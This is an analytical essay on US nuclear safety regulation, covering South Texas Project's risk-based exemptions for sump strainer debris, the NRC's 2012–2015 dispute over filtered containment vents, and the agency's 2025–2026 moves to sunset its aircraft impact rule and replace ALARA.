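Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10-inch break at one weld releases 150 pounds of fine fibre and a 14-inch break releases 195 pounds. If 14 inches is the smallest break size that exceeds the limit, the method counts every break of at least 14 inches at that weld as core damage, even though some larger breaks might point away from the insulation and release less. If breaks of at least 14 inches occur there 3 times in a billion years, the weld adds 3 in a billion per year to CDF.

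Write $d_i$ for the smallest break that exceeds the limit at weld $i$, and $f_i(d_i)$ for the yearly frequency of breaks at least that large. The increase in CDF from clogged strainers is

$$\Delta F = \sum_i f_i(d_i),$$

summed over the welds where a break could exceed the limit. The break frequencies came from an NRC report that had asked experts how often pipes would break at different sizes.

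Debris inside the reactor needed a separate analysis, in which the owner treated breaks in the *hot legs* (the pipes that carry heated water out of the reactor) differently from breaks in the *cold legs* (the pipes that bring cooler water back). The table shows the treatment for each kind of break.

| Question | Breaks covered by tests or simulation | Breaks assumed to cause core damage |
|---|---|---|
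| Will the strainers clog? | Those producing no more fine fibre than the 2008 test | Those producing more |
| Will the fuel stay cool after a hot-leg break? | Up to 16 inches, by simulation with the normal flow paths through the core fully blocked | More than 16 inches |
| Will the fuel stay cool after a cold-leg break? | Those that keep debris in the core within limits the NRC had already accepted | None added for this reason |

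The 16-inch limit was also cautious because the owner simplified the analysis by assuming that all larger hot-leg breaks would stop the cooling. Some would not have, according to the NRC's notice granting the exemptions, *STP Nuclear Operating Company; South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017).

RoverD also made the owner less vulnerable to another increase in the estimated zone of damage, like the one from 7 to 17 diameters. The test result is a quantity of debris, so it would remain valid, and the engineers would only need to recalculate which breaks produce more debris than that.

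### The result

The final application estimated the increase in CDF at 1.5 in 10 million a year and the increase in large early releases at 3.75 in 10 billion a year. Both fell in the lowest band of Regulatory Guide 1.174. The increase in CDF was about a seventh of its limit for that band, and the increase in large early releases was less than 1/250 of its limit.

This CDF figure was less than a third of the one from 2011, even though it came from a method that assumes the worst, which should normally give a higher figure than one that aims for the most realistic estimate. The change in the model of pipe-break frequencies may explain part of the difference. Billings and colleagues call the results "essentially unchanged", which is fair only in that both were well within the limits.

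The low risk made the insulation work hard to justify. Under the flood example's invented figures for the plant's remaining life and the harm done by an accident, replacing the insulation at both reactors would spare the public an average of 9 person-rem but expose workers to 176. The benefit would be worth about $137,000, and the work would cost at least $43 million. If the true increase in CDF were ten times the estimate, the work would still expose workers to about twice the dose it spared the public.

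The owner argued in a 2015 draft, which the NRC published, that even the calculated risk was a large overestimate, because the welds were unlikely to deteriorate in ways that would cause a break and a real break would probably release less debris than the method assumed. This argument is reasonable for the breaks the method counts as failures.

It would be more dangerous if the test had made the strainers look better than they were. RoverD assigns no debris risk to a break that produces no more debris than the tested amount, so it would wrongly treat some smaller breaks as safe, and smaller breaks are more common. The owner had some protection against this because the 2008 test included a deliberately high estimate of chemical debris, as well as calcium silicate that the owner later removed from the vessel nozzles. NRC staff had also watched some of the testing.

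### The exemptions

The owner couldn't refuse the insulation work just because it cost too much. The NRC interpreted its cooling rules as requiring a deterministic analysis that covered the worst breaks. South Texas could not pass such an analysis, so it needed exemptions as well as licence changes.

The NRC issued both on 11 July 2017. The exemptions covered part of 10 CFR 50.46, the main rule on emergency cooling, and general design criteria 35 (emergency core cooling), 38 (removing heat from the containment) and 41 (cleaning the containment atmosphere). They applied only to the effects of debris from breaks that produced more debris than had been tested and from hot-leg breaks over 16 inches. For all other breaks, the owner still had to use a deterministic analysis. The NRC's *South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2* (2017), a list of the approval documents, shows that on the same day the agency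 closed its 2004 request to the plant.

The NRC found special circumstances for the exemptions because the purpose of the rules could be achieved without a deterministic analysis of these breaks. The money saved was not a ground for the exemptions. The NRC also found that the change met all five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174, including defence in depth.

### The advisory committee's questions

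The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had followed the project since 2012. It gives its collective view only in letters, so the questions at its May 2017 meeting were those of individual members.

The most important point for other plants, raised by Michael Corradini and John Stetkar, is that South Texas has fan coolers that can remove heat from the containment even if every sump clogs. Stetkar said a plant without them would almost certainly have a large release if its sumps clogged and its core was damaged. At South Texas, the calculated frequency of large early releases was 1/400 of the frequency of core damage from debris. If another plant had the same increase in core damage frequency but no fan coolers, and the releases came early, the frequency of large early releases would rise by about 1.5 in 10 million a year. That would exceed the lowest band's limit of 1 in 10 million,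 so the NRC would also have to consider the plant's total risk.

Gordon Skillman asked how thoroughly the plant cleaned the containment after maintenance. Michael Murray, the plant's regulatory affairs manager, said he inspected his own area three times late in each shutdown, looking inside cabinets and behind equipment for anything as small as a cable tie. An NRC inspector then checked the work.

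Dana Powers was concerned about the effort the review had taken. The staff had held more than 40 public meetings and asked more than 400 questions, and about ten more plants wanted to use a risk-based method. Powers asked whether research could make their reviews easier. Victor Cusumano of the NRC expected most of the reduction in work to come from a standard application and a shared industry report on debris inside the reactor, which nearly all the later applicants could use.

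The committee issued its letter on 18 May, and the staff replied on 16 June, according to the NRC's *ACRS 2017 Letter Reports*.

### What the owner must still do, and who followed

The calculation is valid only while the containment matches the model, so the owner must check whether any change to the plant would alter its insulation or coatings, or add metals such as aluminium that contribute to chemical debris. If workers find more potential debris than the analysis allowed for, a new licence condition requires the owner to take compensating measures immediately and correct the problem within 90 days. This limit applies only to debris that a pipe break could produce, and the plant's ordinary time limits apply to any other blockage.

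The owner had also made pipe breaks less likely by strengthening or replacing welds on the steam generators and the pressuriser, which keeps the cooling water under pressure, and by treating the welds on one reactor vessel to reduce stress. It planned to treat the other vessel's welds at the next shutdown.

Most plant owners preferred conventional methods to a risk-based one like South Texas's. By May 2017, 18 plants had closed the issue with existing models, and another 28 reactors planned to use refined deterministic tests. The Vogtle plant in Georgia had recently submitted its own risk-based analysis, and the NRC expected preliminary documents from at least one more plant within months.

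Billings and colleagues describe the South Texas approach as "easily transferred to other utilities". That is plausible for the strainer calculation, since another owner could use its own test result and containment model. But the NRC approved the simulations of debris inside the reactor only for South Texas, and another owner would need to show that its containment could survive if the sumps clogged.

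## Filtered vents after Fukushima, 2012–2015: the regulator's staff and its commissioners disagree

In November 2012 the NRC's staff asked the agency's five commissioners to order filtered vents at 31 reactors. The staff's best estimate was that each vent would cost about $16 million and bring $1.3 million in benefits. A low calculated risk had helped an owner avoid expensive work at South Texas, and this calculation also favoured leaving the plants as they were. The staff recommended the vents anyway, but the commissioners rejected the recommendation.

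### Why small containments need vents

The 31 plants are boiling-water reactors, in which the core turns water directly into steam. Twenty-three have a containment design called Mark I, and eight have one called Mark II. A Mark I containment is one-eighth the size of the containment at a pressurised water reactor, and a Mark II is one-sixth, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Pressure Venting Improvements to Be Required for Some Nuclear Plants* (2013).

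A small containment can cope with a burst pipe because it holds a large pool of water. Steam flows from the *drywell*, the space around the reactor, into the *wetwell*, where the pool condenses it. But if the plant cannot remove heat from the pool, pressure builds up. Overheated fuel makes this worse by producing hydrogen, which does not condense. The NRC staff's *Probabilistic Risk Evaluation* gives the design pressure of Mark I containments as 56 to 62 pounds per square inch. Owners' studies estimated that these containments would probably fail at 98 to 190 pounds per square inch.

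Operators can prevent this kind of failure by opening a vent, which lowers the pressure and makes it easier to pump water into the reactor. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power and the operators could not vent the containments successfully. Three cores melted, and hydrogen leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded.

Once the fuel has melted, however, opening a vent means deliberately releasing radioactive material. Gas vented through the wetwell first bubbles through the pool, which traps much of that material, but gas vented straight from the drywell bypasses the pool. A filter on the vent line catches material in both cases. The staff assumed it would let through a tenth of what reached it from the wetwell and a thousandth of what reached it from the drywell.

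A filter is of little use if the gas escapes some other way. Molten fuel can drop out of the reactor vessel, spread across the drywell floor and melt through the containment's steel liner. Operators can prevent this by putting water on the floor, so a filter is fully effective only if the drywell also has a water supply.

The NRC had known for decades that these containments would probably fail if a core melted. One NRC study estimated the chance at about 75% for a Mark I plant. The owners of seven plants gave estimates ranging from about 64% at Limerick in Pennsylvania to 98% at Pilgrim in Massachusetts. The NRC had accepted this partly because boiling-water reactors have many systems for getting water to the core, which lowers their estimated CDF. But a long loss of power can disable many of those systems at once, as it did at Fukushima.

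### The four options

In March 2012 the NRC ordered all 31 reactors to have reliable vents. It issued the order under the adequate-protection exception, so it did not consider cost. Operators would use the vents before the fuel was damaged, to release mildly radioactive steam and keep the core cool. The vents did not have to withstand the heat, pressure, hydrogen and radiation that follow core damage.

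The staff then considered whether to require more, and presented four options in the NRC's *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems* (SECY-12-0157, 2012). The table gives the costs and benefits per reactor from an attachment to that paper, *Evaluation of Options*. The benefits depend on how often core damage occurs.

| Option | Cost | Benefit at 1 accident in 50,000 years | Benefit at 1 accident in 5,000 years |
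|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Keep the March 2012 order | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2. Vent that works after core damage | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | $7.8 million |
| 3. The same vent with a filter | $16.1 million | $1.3 million | $13.4 million |
| 4. Performance standard that each owner meets in its own way | Between options 2 and 3 | Not estimated per reactor | Not estimated per reactor |

Under Option 4, the NRC would decide how much radioactive material a plant must hold back, and the owner could use the pool, water sprays, a filter or some combination. The staff called parts of their analysis of this option "highly speculative" because nobody had yet designed the standard.

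The staff based the lower frequency on earlier plant studies and their own judgement. Few of those studies covered earthquakes and other external events, so the staff used the higher frequency to see how much an error in the lower one would matter. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licences. Over that time, the lower frequency implies about a 1.5% chance of at least one such accident among them, and the higher one about a 14% chance.

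The staff valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000, the standard figure at the time, and discounted benefits at 3% a year. They estimated that a filtered vent would spare the public 8.2 person-rem per reactor-year. Discounting reduces 25 years of benefits to the equivalent of 17.6 years, so the avoided dose was worth about $290,000. Most of the remaining benefit came from avoided property damage, worth $600,000 outside the plant and $430,000 on the site.

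### How far the numbers supported the filter

On the staff's best estimate, a filtered vent returned 8 cents for every dollar spent. That was a lower return than the 12p per pound for Automatic Train Protection, which the British government had rejected. The unfiltered vent also failed the cost test, returning 38 cents per dollar.

When the staff assumed a tenfold higher accident frequency, the unfiltered vent now showed a net benefit of $5.7 million per reactor, but the filtered vent still had a net cost of $2.7 million. The filtered vent showed a net benefit, of about $350,000, only when the staff also doubled the value of a person-rem to $4,000.

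Even that result does not justify the filter. The staff had compared each option with doing nothing, so they counted everything the plain vent would have achieved among the filtered vent's benefits. Under the same favourable assumptions, the plain vent gained $7.4 million. Adding the filter would have cost a further $14.1 million and brought only $7.1 million more in benefits. The filter was not worth its extra cost in any of the staff's main cases.

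The case for a filter depended more on how much radioactive material the pool would catch. In one of the main simulations, the containment burst from excess pressure, the public received 310,000 person-rem, and property damage outside the plant came to $850 million. The staff also ran a much more pessimistic simulation, in which operators vented from the drywell, and the pool and sprays caught very little. There, the economic loss rose to $33 billion, and a filter reduced the public's dose by nearly 4 million person-rem.

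Avoiding a loss on that scale would be worth $11.6 million per reactor in property and $5.6 million in radiation dose, valued at $4,000 per person-rem. Together these slightly exceed the cost of a filtered vent, even without assuming a higher accident frequency. This is the best numerical argument for the filter, but it holds only if every accident is as bad as the one in the pessimistic simulation and the filter prevents all of the economic loss.

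The costs were uncertain too. Some people the staff consulted thought a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million. The plain vent may also have been more expensive than it looked. In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, a fuller version of the calculation, the staff estimated that the vent would cost $124 million to $205 million for all 31 reactors, or $4 million to $6.6 million each, partly because Mark II plants would need shields to stop molten fuel from melting pipes and letting gas bypass the pool.

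### The considerations without numbers

NRC guidance allowed the staff to weigh *qualitative factors*, meaning considerations they could not express in money. The staff discussed eleven and gave most weight to defence in depth.

These containments would probably fail if a core melted, and the public would have to rely on evacuation alone. Evacuation had protected people around Fukushima from high doses, but it could not protect their land, homes and businesses. The staff argued that a filter would strengthen the containment and make it less dependent on the other layers.

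They also thought a filter would make it easier for operators to decide to vent during an accident. Without one, operators may hesitate to release radioactive gas over nearby towns, and the containment could burst if they delay.

Other factors concerned what the calculation left out. The NRC's standard method covered one reactor at a time, although 23 of the 31 reactors shared a site with at least one other. It also excluded accidents involving spent fuel, which these plants store in pools inside the reactor buildings.

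Two considerations counted against acting. First, the NRC's 1985 policy was that existing reactors needed no further measures against severe accidents unless significant new safety information emerged. Second, imposing a requirement on these containments alone might mean treating reactor designs inconsistently.

For the whole group, the staff estimated that filtered vents would cost $520 million to $670 million and bring $42 million to $87 million in measurable benefits. To make up the difference, the unquantified benefits would have to be worth as much as $630 million. The staff concluded that they were, and said their recommendation rested on "the assignment of a high value to each of the qualitative benefits identified". They ranked the options on each factor but did not say how much any factor was worth.

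It is possible to work out what they would have had to believe. On the per-reactor figures, adding a filter to the plain vent cost $13.5 million more than the measurable benefit it added. If $H$ is the further harm that the filter would need to prevent in each accident, then

$$H = \frac{\$13.5\text{ million}}{0.00002 \times 17.6} \approx \$38\text{ billion}.$$

This is more than the entire economic loss in the staff's pessimistic simulation, but it is not absurd for a national disaster, since the staff cited estimates of about $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A commissioner could have supported the filter by arguing that a release on the scale of Fukushima would do tens of billions of dollars of damage that the main simulations had missed. But the staff never presented the choice to the commissioners in those terms for the filter alone. Their break-even chart covered only the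 complete filtered vent.

### Why European plants already had filters

The staff also noted that most other countries with Mark I or Mark II containments had fitted filtered vents or planned to, and that some required them on other types of reactor. Many of these countries had adopted a version of defence in depth that included a separate layer for severe accidents and aimed to avoid displacing people living nearby.

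Sweden's government required its plants to limit the release of radioactive caesium in a severe accident to about 0.1% of the amount in the core, so that an accident would not make large areas of land unusable. All Swedish plants had filtered vents by the end of the 1980s. In West Germany, the government's expert reactor safety commission recommended filters after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and owners installed them without waiting for a legal order.

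Sweden's decision on filters started from a limit on contamination, and Germany's started from expert advice. Neither country required the filter to pass a test like the one in the American backfit rule. American law had no equivalent contamination limit, and the NRC's staff did not consider economic losses when they decided what adequate protection required.

European experience is therefore weak evidence that filters were worth their cost. It did show that manufacturers could already supply working filters, and the staff drew on discussions with foreign plants to estimate that installing one would cost $15 million.

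### The commissioners order a cheaper vent

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and the nuclear industry both preferred Option 4. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed that each owner work out a filtering strategy for its own plant, using existing equipment where possible. According to an NRC transcript of a meeting with the commissioners, the industry argued that gas would bypass a filter if nobody cooled the molten fuel.

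Option 4 would take longer. The institute itself expected at least 24 months of meetings before owners could begin detailed work. Pilgrim Watch, a citizens' group concerned with the Pilgrim plant, called Option 4 a "do nothing now" approach and supported the filter.

The commissioners announced on 19 March 2013 that they had chosen Option 2, the unfiltered vent that would work after core damage. They gave the staff 60 days to finalise the order. The staff then had a year to study filtering and until March 2017 to complete a rule on it, according to the NRC's press release. The study had to cover both filters and ways of getting a similar result from existing equipment.

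Only the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, supported ordering filters immediately, according to *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, an account by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. William Ostendorff, William Magwood and George Apostolakis preferred to pursue filtering through a rule, and Kristine Svinicki voted against the order, making the vote 4 to 1 against an immediate order. Another version of the group's announcement, Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), gives the vote as 3 to 2, apparently because it counts Ostendorff as a supporter of filters.

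Svinicki had explained her doubts at a conference a year earlier. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question*, in her view no plant in the United States would ever need a filter, because too many things would have to go wrong first. The organisation replied that the commissioners had unanimously ordered vents, and that the same things would have to go wrong before anyone used a vent, with or without a filter.

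This reply was wrong about the vents ordered in March 2012. Operators would open those before core damage, when the steam was only mildly radioactive, so a plant would need a filter only if something further went wrong. The reply is a better criticism of the 2013 decision, because the new vents were meant for use after core damage. If such an accident was too unlikely to justify a filter, the commissioners needed another reason to require the vent.

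The commissioners had a reason to order the vent without the filter, because the vent alone cost far less and provided more than half the measurable benefit. But it had also failed the cost-benefit test on the staff's best estimate, so the numbers alone could not have justified the order. The commissioners and the staff agreed that judgement should carry some weight but disagreed about how much.

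The NRC issued the order in June 2013. The first phase required owners to fit a wetwell vent that would work in a severe accident. The second required them either to add a similar drywell vent or to show that they were unlikely to need one. Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear warned that the decision might limit what operators could do in an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute welcomed the decision, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

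### Judgement against an incomplete calculation

The main objection to the staff's recommendation is that their method could have justified almost any requirement. If analysts can place a high value on every unquantified benefit without saying how high, they can make up any shortfall between a requirement's quantified benefits and its cost. The backfit rule's cost test would then seldom block a requirement that the staff wanted.

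The staff's list of factors also made their case look stronger than it was. Defence in depth, independent barriers, external events and accidents at several reactors overlap heavily, since all four reflect the worry that one earthquake or flood could disable every safeguard at once. Other factors did not distinguish the filter from the cheaper vent. For example, the staff ranked the two options equally for controlling hydrogen because either would release it.

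The opposite objection is that a decision based only on the numbers would have given no weight to anything they left out. The NRC's method excluded accidents involving several reactors at once, even though three had just melted down together at Fukushima. By February 2012, owners had considered filtered vents in studies covering 55 American reactors, and none had found them worth the cost. Those findings are weaker evidence against the vents if the studies had similar gaps.

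Leaving out accidents involving several reactors mattered less than some other gaps. If three reactors melt down and each has a filter, each filter still prevents one reactor's release, so the benefit per reactor need not change. The omission is serious if radiation from one damaged reactor keeps workers from saving the next, because the estimated accident frequency is then too low. But the staff had already tested a frequency ten times higher, and the filter's added benefits were still worth less than its extra cost over the plain vent.

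The unquantified arguments were therefore stronger for a vent that would survive a severe accident than for the filter. The staff would have made a better case for the filter by focusing on their doubts about the pool and explaining how poorly it would have to perform for the filter to be worth buying.

The commissioners also wanted clearer rules for such arguments, so in their 2013 decision they told the staff to submit a paper on qualitative factors. In March 2015 they approved an update to the NRC's guidance to make the use of these factors clearer and more consistent, but they did not forbid it. A draft that the NRC published in 2017 collected methods for assessing the factors, including break-even calculations.

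### Water in place of a filter

Meanwhile, owners were deciding how to comply with the second phase of the order. Most planned to pump water into the reactor or the drywell through connections outside the reactor building. The water would cool the molten fuel and protect the liner. Operators could also control the flow to keep the wetwell vent usable, so that escaping gas would still pass through the pool.

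In June 2015, the staff no longer recommended that plants add filters as well, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015). In place of the general accident frequency they had used in 2012, they used a probabilistic risk assessment of long power failures. It covered earthquakes, equipment breakdowns and human error, and gave a lower core damage frequency. The staff had also tested how sensitive the results were to human error, and were now more confident in their numbers.

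The staff found that both water and venting were necessary to keep the containment intact. Water also reduced releases in many accidents where a filter would have been less effective because the gas would have bypassed it. A filter reduced contamination and long-term doses further, but the staff concluded that it would not substantially improve safety.

The staff had already assumed in 2012 that a portable pump could deliver about 300 gallons of water a minute. The owners' plans made that assumption more credible by including water in the equipment and procedures for a severe accident. But a pump needs a crew to connect and run it, whereas a filter can work with little human help. The staff also assumed in 2012 that if the vent failed to open, heat and radiation would prevent workers from using the pump. The connections outside the building should reduce that danger.

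The staff had also changed the most important test. In 2012 senior managers had decided that filtered vents would be a substantial safety improvement, and the argument was about cost. In 2015 the staff compared the remaining risk with the NRC's safety goals, which concern the chance that someone living near a plant will die from an accident. They found no risk of early deaths in the accidents they modelled, and a cancer risk less than a tenth of the goal. In a separate calculation, the risks stayed within the goals even if everyone sheltered in place instead of evacuating.

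These results are reassuring about deaths, but they largely leave out a filter's main benefit, which is keeping land habitable. The safety goals do not measure that benefit, so once a plant meets them without a filter, no reduction in contamination can make the filter a substantial improvement under this test.

The staff still wanted a rule that would write the 2013 order into the NRC's regulations and explicitly require owners to be able to add water from outside after core damage. The staff expected this to cost very little because owners were already planning to do it. In August 2015 the commissioners rejected even this limited rule and left only the order in place. The order did not specifically require water from outside, so the measure that had replaced the filter depended on how owners had chosen to comply with the order.

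## The US nuclear regulator removes its own rules, 2025–2026

In 2015 the NRC's commissioners declined to adopt a new rule on vents. In 2025, on the president's orders, the agency began removing existing rules.

On 23 May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it. The order set a goal of 400 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. By March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rulemakings, on subjects from medical isotopes to exports.

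The NRC's "sunset" rule came from a different order, Executive Order 14270, which Trump signed in April 2025. It required the NRC to give certain regulations an expiry date one year away. The NRC could extend the date after asking the public about the costs and benefits. The order exempted permitting systems that Congress had authorised, and the NRC concluded in *The Sunset Rule* (2025) that this and other exceptions covered the vast majority of its regulations.

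The NRC nevertheless picked out several exempt regulations that it considered outdated. They included procedures for early decisions on reactor sites, which applicants had last used in the 1970s, and procedures for fast-track hearings, which nobody had ever used. These regulations expire on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them. Future regulations that fall under the order will also expire, after no more than five years according to Nuclear News.

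The NRC used a quick process meant for uncontroversial changes, in which a change takes effect unless someone submits a significant objection. This suited removing procedures that nobody used, but the NRC had also included its rule on aircraft impacts among the removals.

### The aircraft impact rule

In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if someone deliberately flew a large airliner into the plant. They had to show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, with less reliance on operator action. The NRC did not consider this necessary for adequate protection, so it weighed the cost against the benefit. It quantified only the cost, described the benefit mainly as an "improvement in knowledge" about how new reactors would cope with such an attack, and judged that the benefit was worth the cost.

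In December 2025 the NRC reversed that judgement. It said that if it reconsidered the rule today, the cost would not be justified for future reactors, but it gave no new estimate of the cost or the benefit. Six commenters objected: officials from Nevada and New York, the Institute for Policy Integrity and three private citizens. On 8 January 2026 the NRC withdrew the expiry date for the aircraft rule and let the rest of the package take effect, in a notice also called *The Sunset Rule* (2026). Three months later it answered the objections and restored the expiry date in *The Sunset Rule—Aircraft Impact Assessment* (2026).

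The aircraft rule therefore remains in force. It will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, which it can do by up to five years at a time.

Several commenters argued that the NRC could not drop the rule without a formal cost-benefit analysis. The NRC agreed, but replied that it had only set an expiry date. It promised a full analysis, with public comment, before removing the rule. This is only partly reassuring, because the expiry clause, as worded, would let the rule lapse even if the NRC fell behind schedule and did no analysis.

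The NRC also conceded that it had not supported its claim about cost, and now gave its reasons. In 2009 it had in mind large reactors with strong containments, so most of the expected cost came from doing and reviewing the assessment. Many companies now plan smaller reactors that may not need such a containment, and protecting those from an airliner would cost substantially more. The NRC thought better security at airports and in cockpits had made an attack much less likely. It also said that in 2009 it had not expected applications for new construction permits or operating licences for 20 years, but had since received several for new reactors.

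The number of applications adds little support to the NRC's case. More reactors mean more spending on protection but also more reactors protected, so the benefit per dollar stays about the same. The argument about containments is also incomplete. A reactor without a strong containment may cost more to protect because an airliner could do it more damage, in which case the protection is also worth more. The NRC accepted that these designs might have less inherent protection, but said that their smaller size and built-in safety features "at least partially" made up for this. It therefore did not rule out that they would be more vulnerable overall.

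The NRC had reasons to think that the cost had risen and the danger had fallen, so it was not simply treating the unquantified benefit as zero. But it expected the cost to exceed the benefit without having estimated the benefit. It placed a low value on this benefit with no better evidence of its size than the NRC's staff had when they placed a high value on unmeasured benefits in the dispute over filtered vents.

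A break-even calculation would have made the judgement easier to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that protection adds $30 million to the cost of a reactor that will run for 60 years, and that a successful attack would do $15.2 billion of harm, as in the flood example. Without discounting, the protection is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack on that reactor exceeds

$$\frac{\$30\text{ million}}{60 \times \$15.2\text{ billion}} \approx \frac{1}{30{,}000}.$$

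For a fleet of 100 such reactors, that is about one successful attack every 300 years. Nobody can calculate the true frequency from equipment records, but the NRC could say whether it believes it is higher or lower than that, and critics could respond.

The NRC's better argument is that other rules do much of what the aircraft rule does. Section 50.155 of its regulations requires plants to plan for fires and explosions that destroy large areas, including those an aircraft might cause. Applicants who use Part 53, a newer licensing route, must comprehensively assess the risks to their design. Commenters replied that plans for coping with damage are no substitute for a design that resists it. The NRC agreed that Section 50.155 and the aircraft rule had "slightly different objectives", since the aircraft rule relies more on the design and less on the crew. That difference matters more than the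 NRC's wording suggests, because under its own guidance on risk-informed changes, equipment is preferable to procedures. The NRC had also removed the aircraft requirement from the final version of Part 53.

Plants that already comply will keep their aircraft protection in the licensing basis, but not necessarily permanently. The aircraft rule currently has its own test for changes to that protection. The NRC acknowledges that once the rule lapses, owners could make such changes under section 50.59, which lets them alter a plant without prior approval if the alteration passes certain safety tests. Those tests focus on the accidents and equipment failures in the plant's safety analysis, so they may be a poor check on a feature that matters only in a deliberate attack.

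### The proposal to drop ALARA

The NRC's July 2026 proposal on radiation affects many more people. Anyone the NRC licenses to use radioactive material, including hospitals and universities, must keep doses below fixed limits. Even below those limits, they must keep doses *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA).

In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC proposes to replace ALARA with a graded approach to dose management. Basic precautions such as training, monitoring and warning signs would apply at all dose levels. As doses passed set thresholds below the limit, licensees would have to add stricter measures, such as shielding or more careful work planning, to keep people from exceeding the limit. Licensees whose doses were already low would have no separate duty to look for further reductions.

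Executive Order 14300 had described both ALARA and the *linear no-threshold* model behind it as flawed. The model treats cancer risk as proportional to dose, however small. The NRC kept the model in most respects because it found no accepted alternative. The NRC cited research suggesting that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem a worker may receive in a year. The NRC therefore rejected relying on fixed limits alone, which the order had told it to consider.

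The NRC accepts that doses below the limits probably do some harm, but argues that licensees should no longer try to reduce them further because of how people apply ALARA. In the NRC's view, the word "reasonably" no longer limits these efforts, and licensees feel they must adopt any measure that lowers the dose. Many spend far more than the $5,200 at which the NRC values each person-rem avoided. Inspectors may also disagree about what is reasonable.

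These are good reasons for telling licensees when they can stop, but the NRC could do that without abolishing the duty. For example, it could cap what a licensee must spend to avoid a person-rem at the NRC's own dollar value for one. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem for long. Its history gives that view some support. When it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it explained that licensees need only take reasonable measures, and it says the overspending has continued.

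The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry $9.53 million a year, the agency $704,000 and state regulators $244,000, at a 7% discount rate. Companies that use radiation to inspect welds and other metalwork would spend about 33,000 fewer hours a year on paperwork.

In its summary of costs and benefits, the NRC does not estimate any extra radiation that people would receive. It says only that exposure would stay within safe limits. At the NRC's own value of $5,200 per person-rem, an extra 2,000 person-rem a year would roughly cancel out the total saving of about $10.5 million. That is 0.02 rem a year for each of 100,000 people, and on the NRC's figures it would cause about one fatal cancer a year.

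The actual increase at existing sites could be much smaller. Licensees that follow the current rules would automatically comply with the new ones, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, does not expect these licensees to change much. He expects a larger effect on new reactors, whose designers have to decide how much shielding to install. In Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), he describes these designers as trying to hit "a moving target". If they install less shielding, workers could receive higher doses for as long as the plant runs, and adding shielding later would be harder than including it in the design. Experience at existing sites would be of little use in judging this effect on new reactors.

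Nieh also insists that exposure standards are not changing. The numerical limits would stay the same, but licensees would have new ways to exceed them. Workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit. Licensees could ask for higher exposure limits for the public case by case. The NRC would also raise the level at which a site must report radioactive releases to it and consider corrective action, from 10 to 25 thousandths of a rem a year. NRC official David Garmon told a public meeting that sites would still have to monitor and record releases below that level, according to ASNT (2026), a society for non-destructive testing specialists.

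### Responses to the ALARA proposal

The nuclear industry has long argued that complying with ALARA is slow, costly and uncertain, as The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports. In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, went further and argued for raising the dose limits too. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

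Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had sued over the backfit rule in the 1980s, welcomed the NRC's decision to reaffirm that no dose is known to be safe. But he argued that the agency was letting workers and the public receive more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". His objection follows from the model the NRC kept, in which harm is proportional to dose. Under that model, dropping a reasonable precaution does some harm even when everyone stays within the limits. The amount of harm depends on whether licensees have been taking unreasonable precautions, as the NRC believes, or would now drop reasonable ones too.

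The bodies whose advice shaped the existing rules have kept the principle. The International Commission on Radiological Protection included *optimisation*, its term for ALARA, in its latest general recommendations, published in 2007. The equivalent American council made largely consistent recommendations in 2018. The NRC maintains that its graded approach still counts as optimisation, and that complying with its regulations would be evidence of optimisation. That argument is partly circular, because a licensee would count as having optimised its doses by following whatever rules the NRC wrote.

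Some of the newer evidence on low doses supports stricter limits. In 2016 the American council recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5, after studies found cataracts at lower doses than expected. The NRC considers these findings preliminary and has kept the limit at 15 rem.

The proposal could prevent some states from keeping ALARA for their hospitals and laboratories. Many states, known as Agreement States, regulate radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. They must currently adopt the essential objectives of the section that contains the ALARA duty. The NRC wants to move that section into a category that requires state rules to be essentially identical to its own.

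The public comment period closed on 31 August 2026. ASNT reports that several people at the public meeting thought it was too short for such extensive changes, and the NRC refused to extend it.

### The reactor licensing proposal

On the same day in July, the NRC proposed 17 changes to reactor licensing in a 553-page document. The changes would let owners use risk calculations in place of some traditional requirements. According to *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026), the agency's announcement, owners could also use risk to set the size of the emergency planning area around a plant. Companies could begin some work on a site under a general licence once the NRC accepted their application for review. Owners could renew a licence for 40 years at a time instead of 20, which might eventually let a reactor run for a century.

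The savings to industry could reach $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC's announcement contains no estimate of how the package would affect accident risk. One reason may be that most of the changes are optional, so their effect on safety will depend on which owners use them and how.

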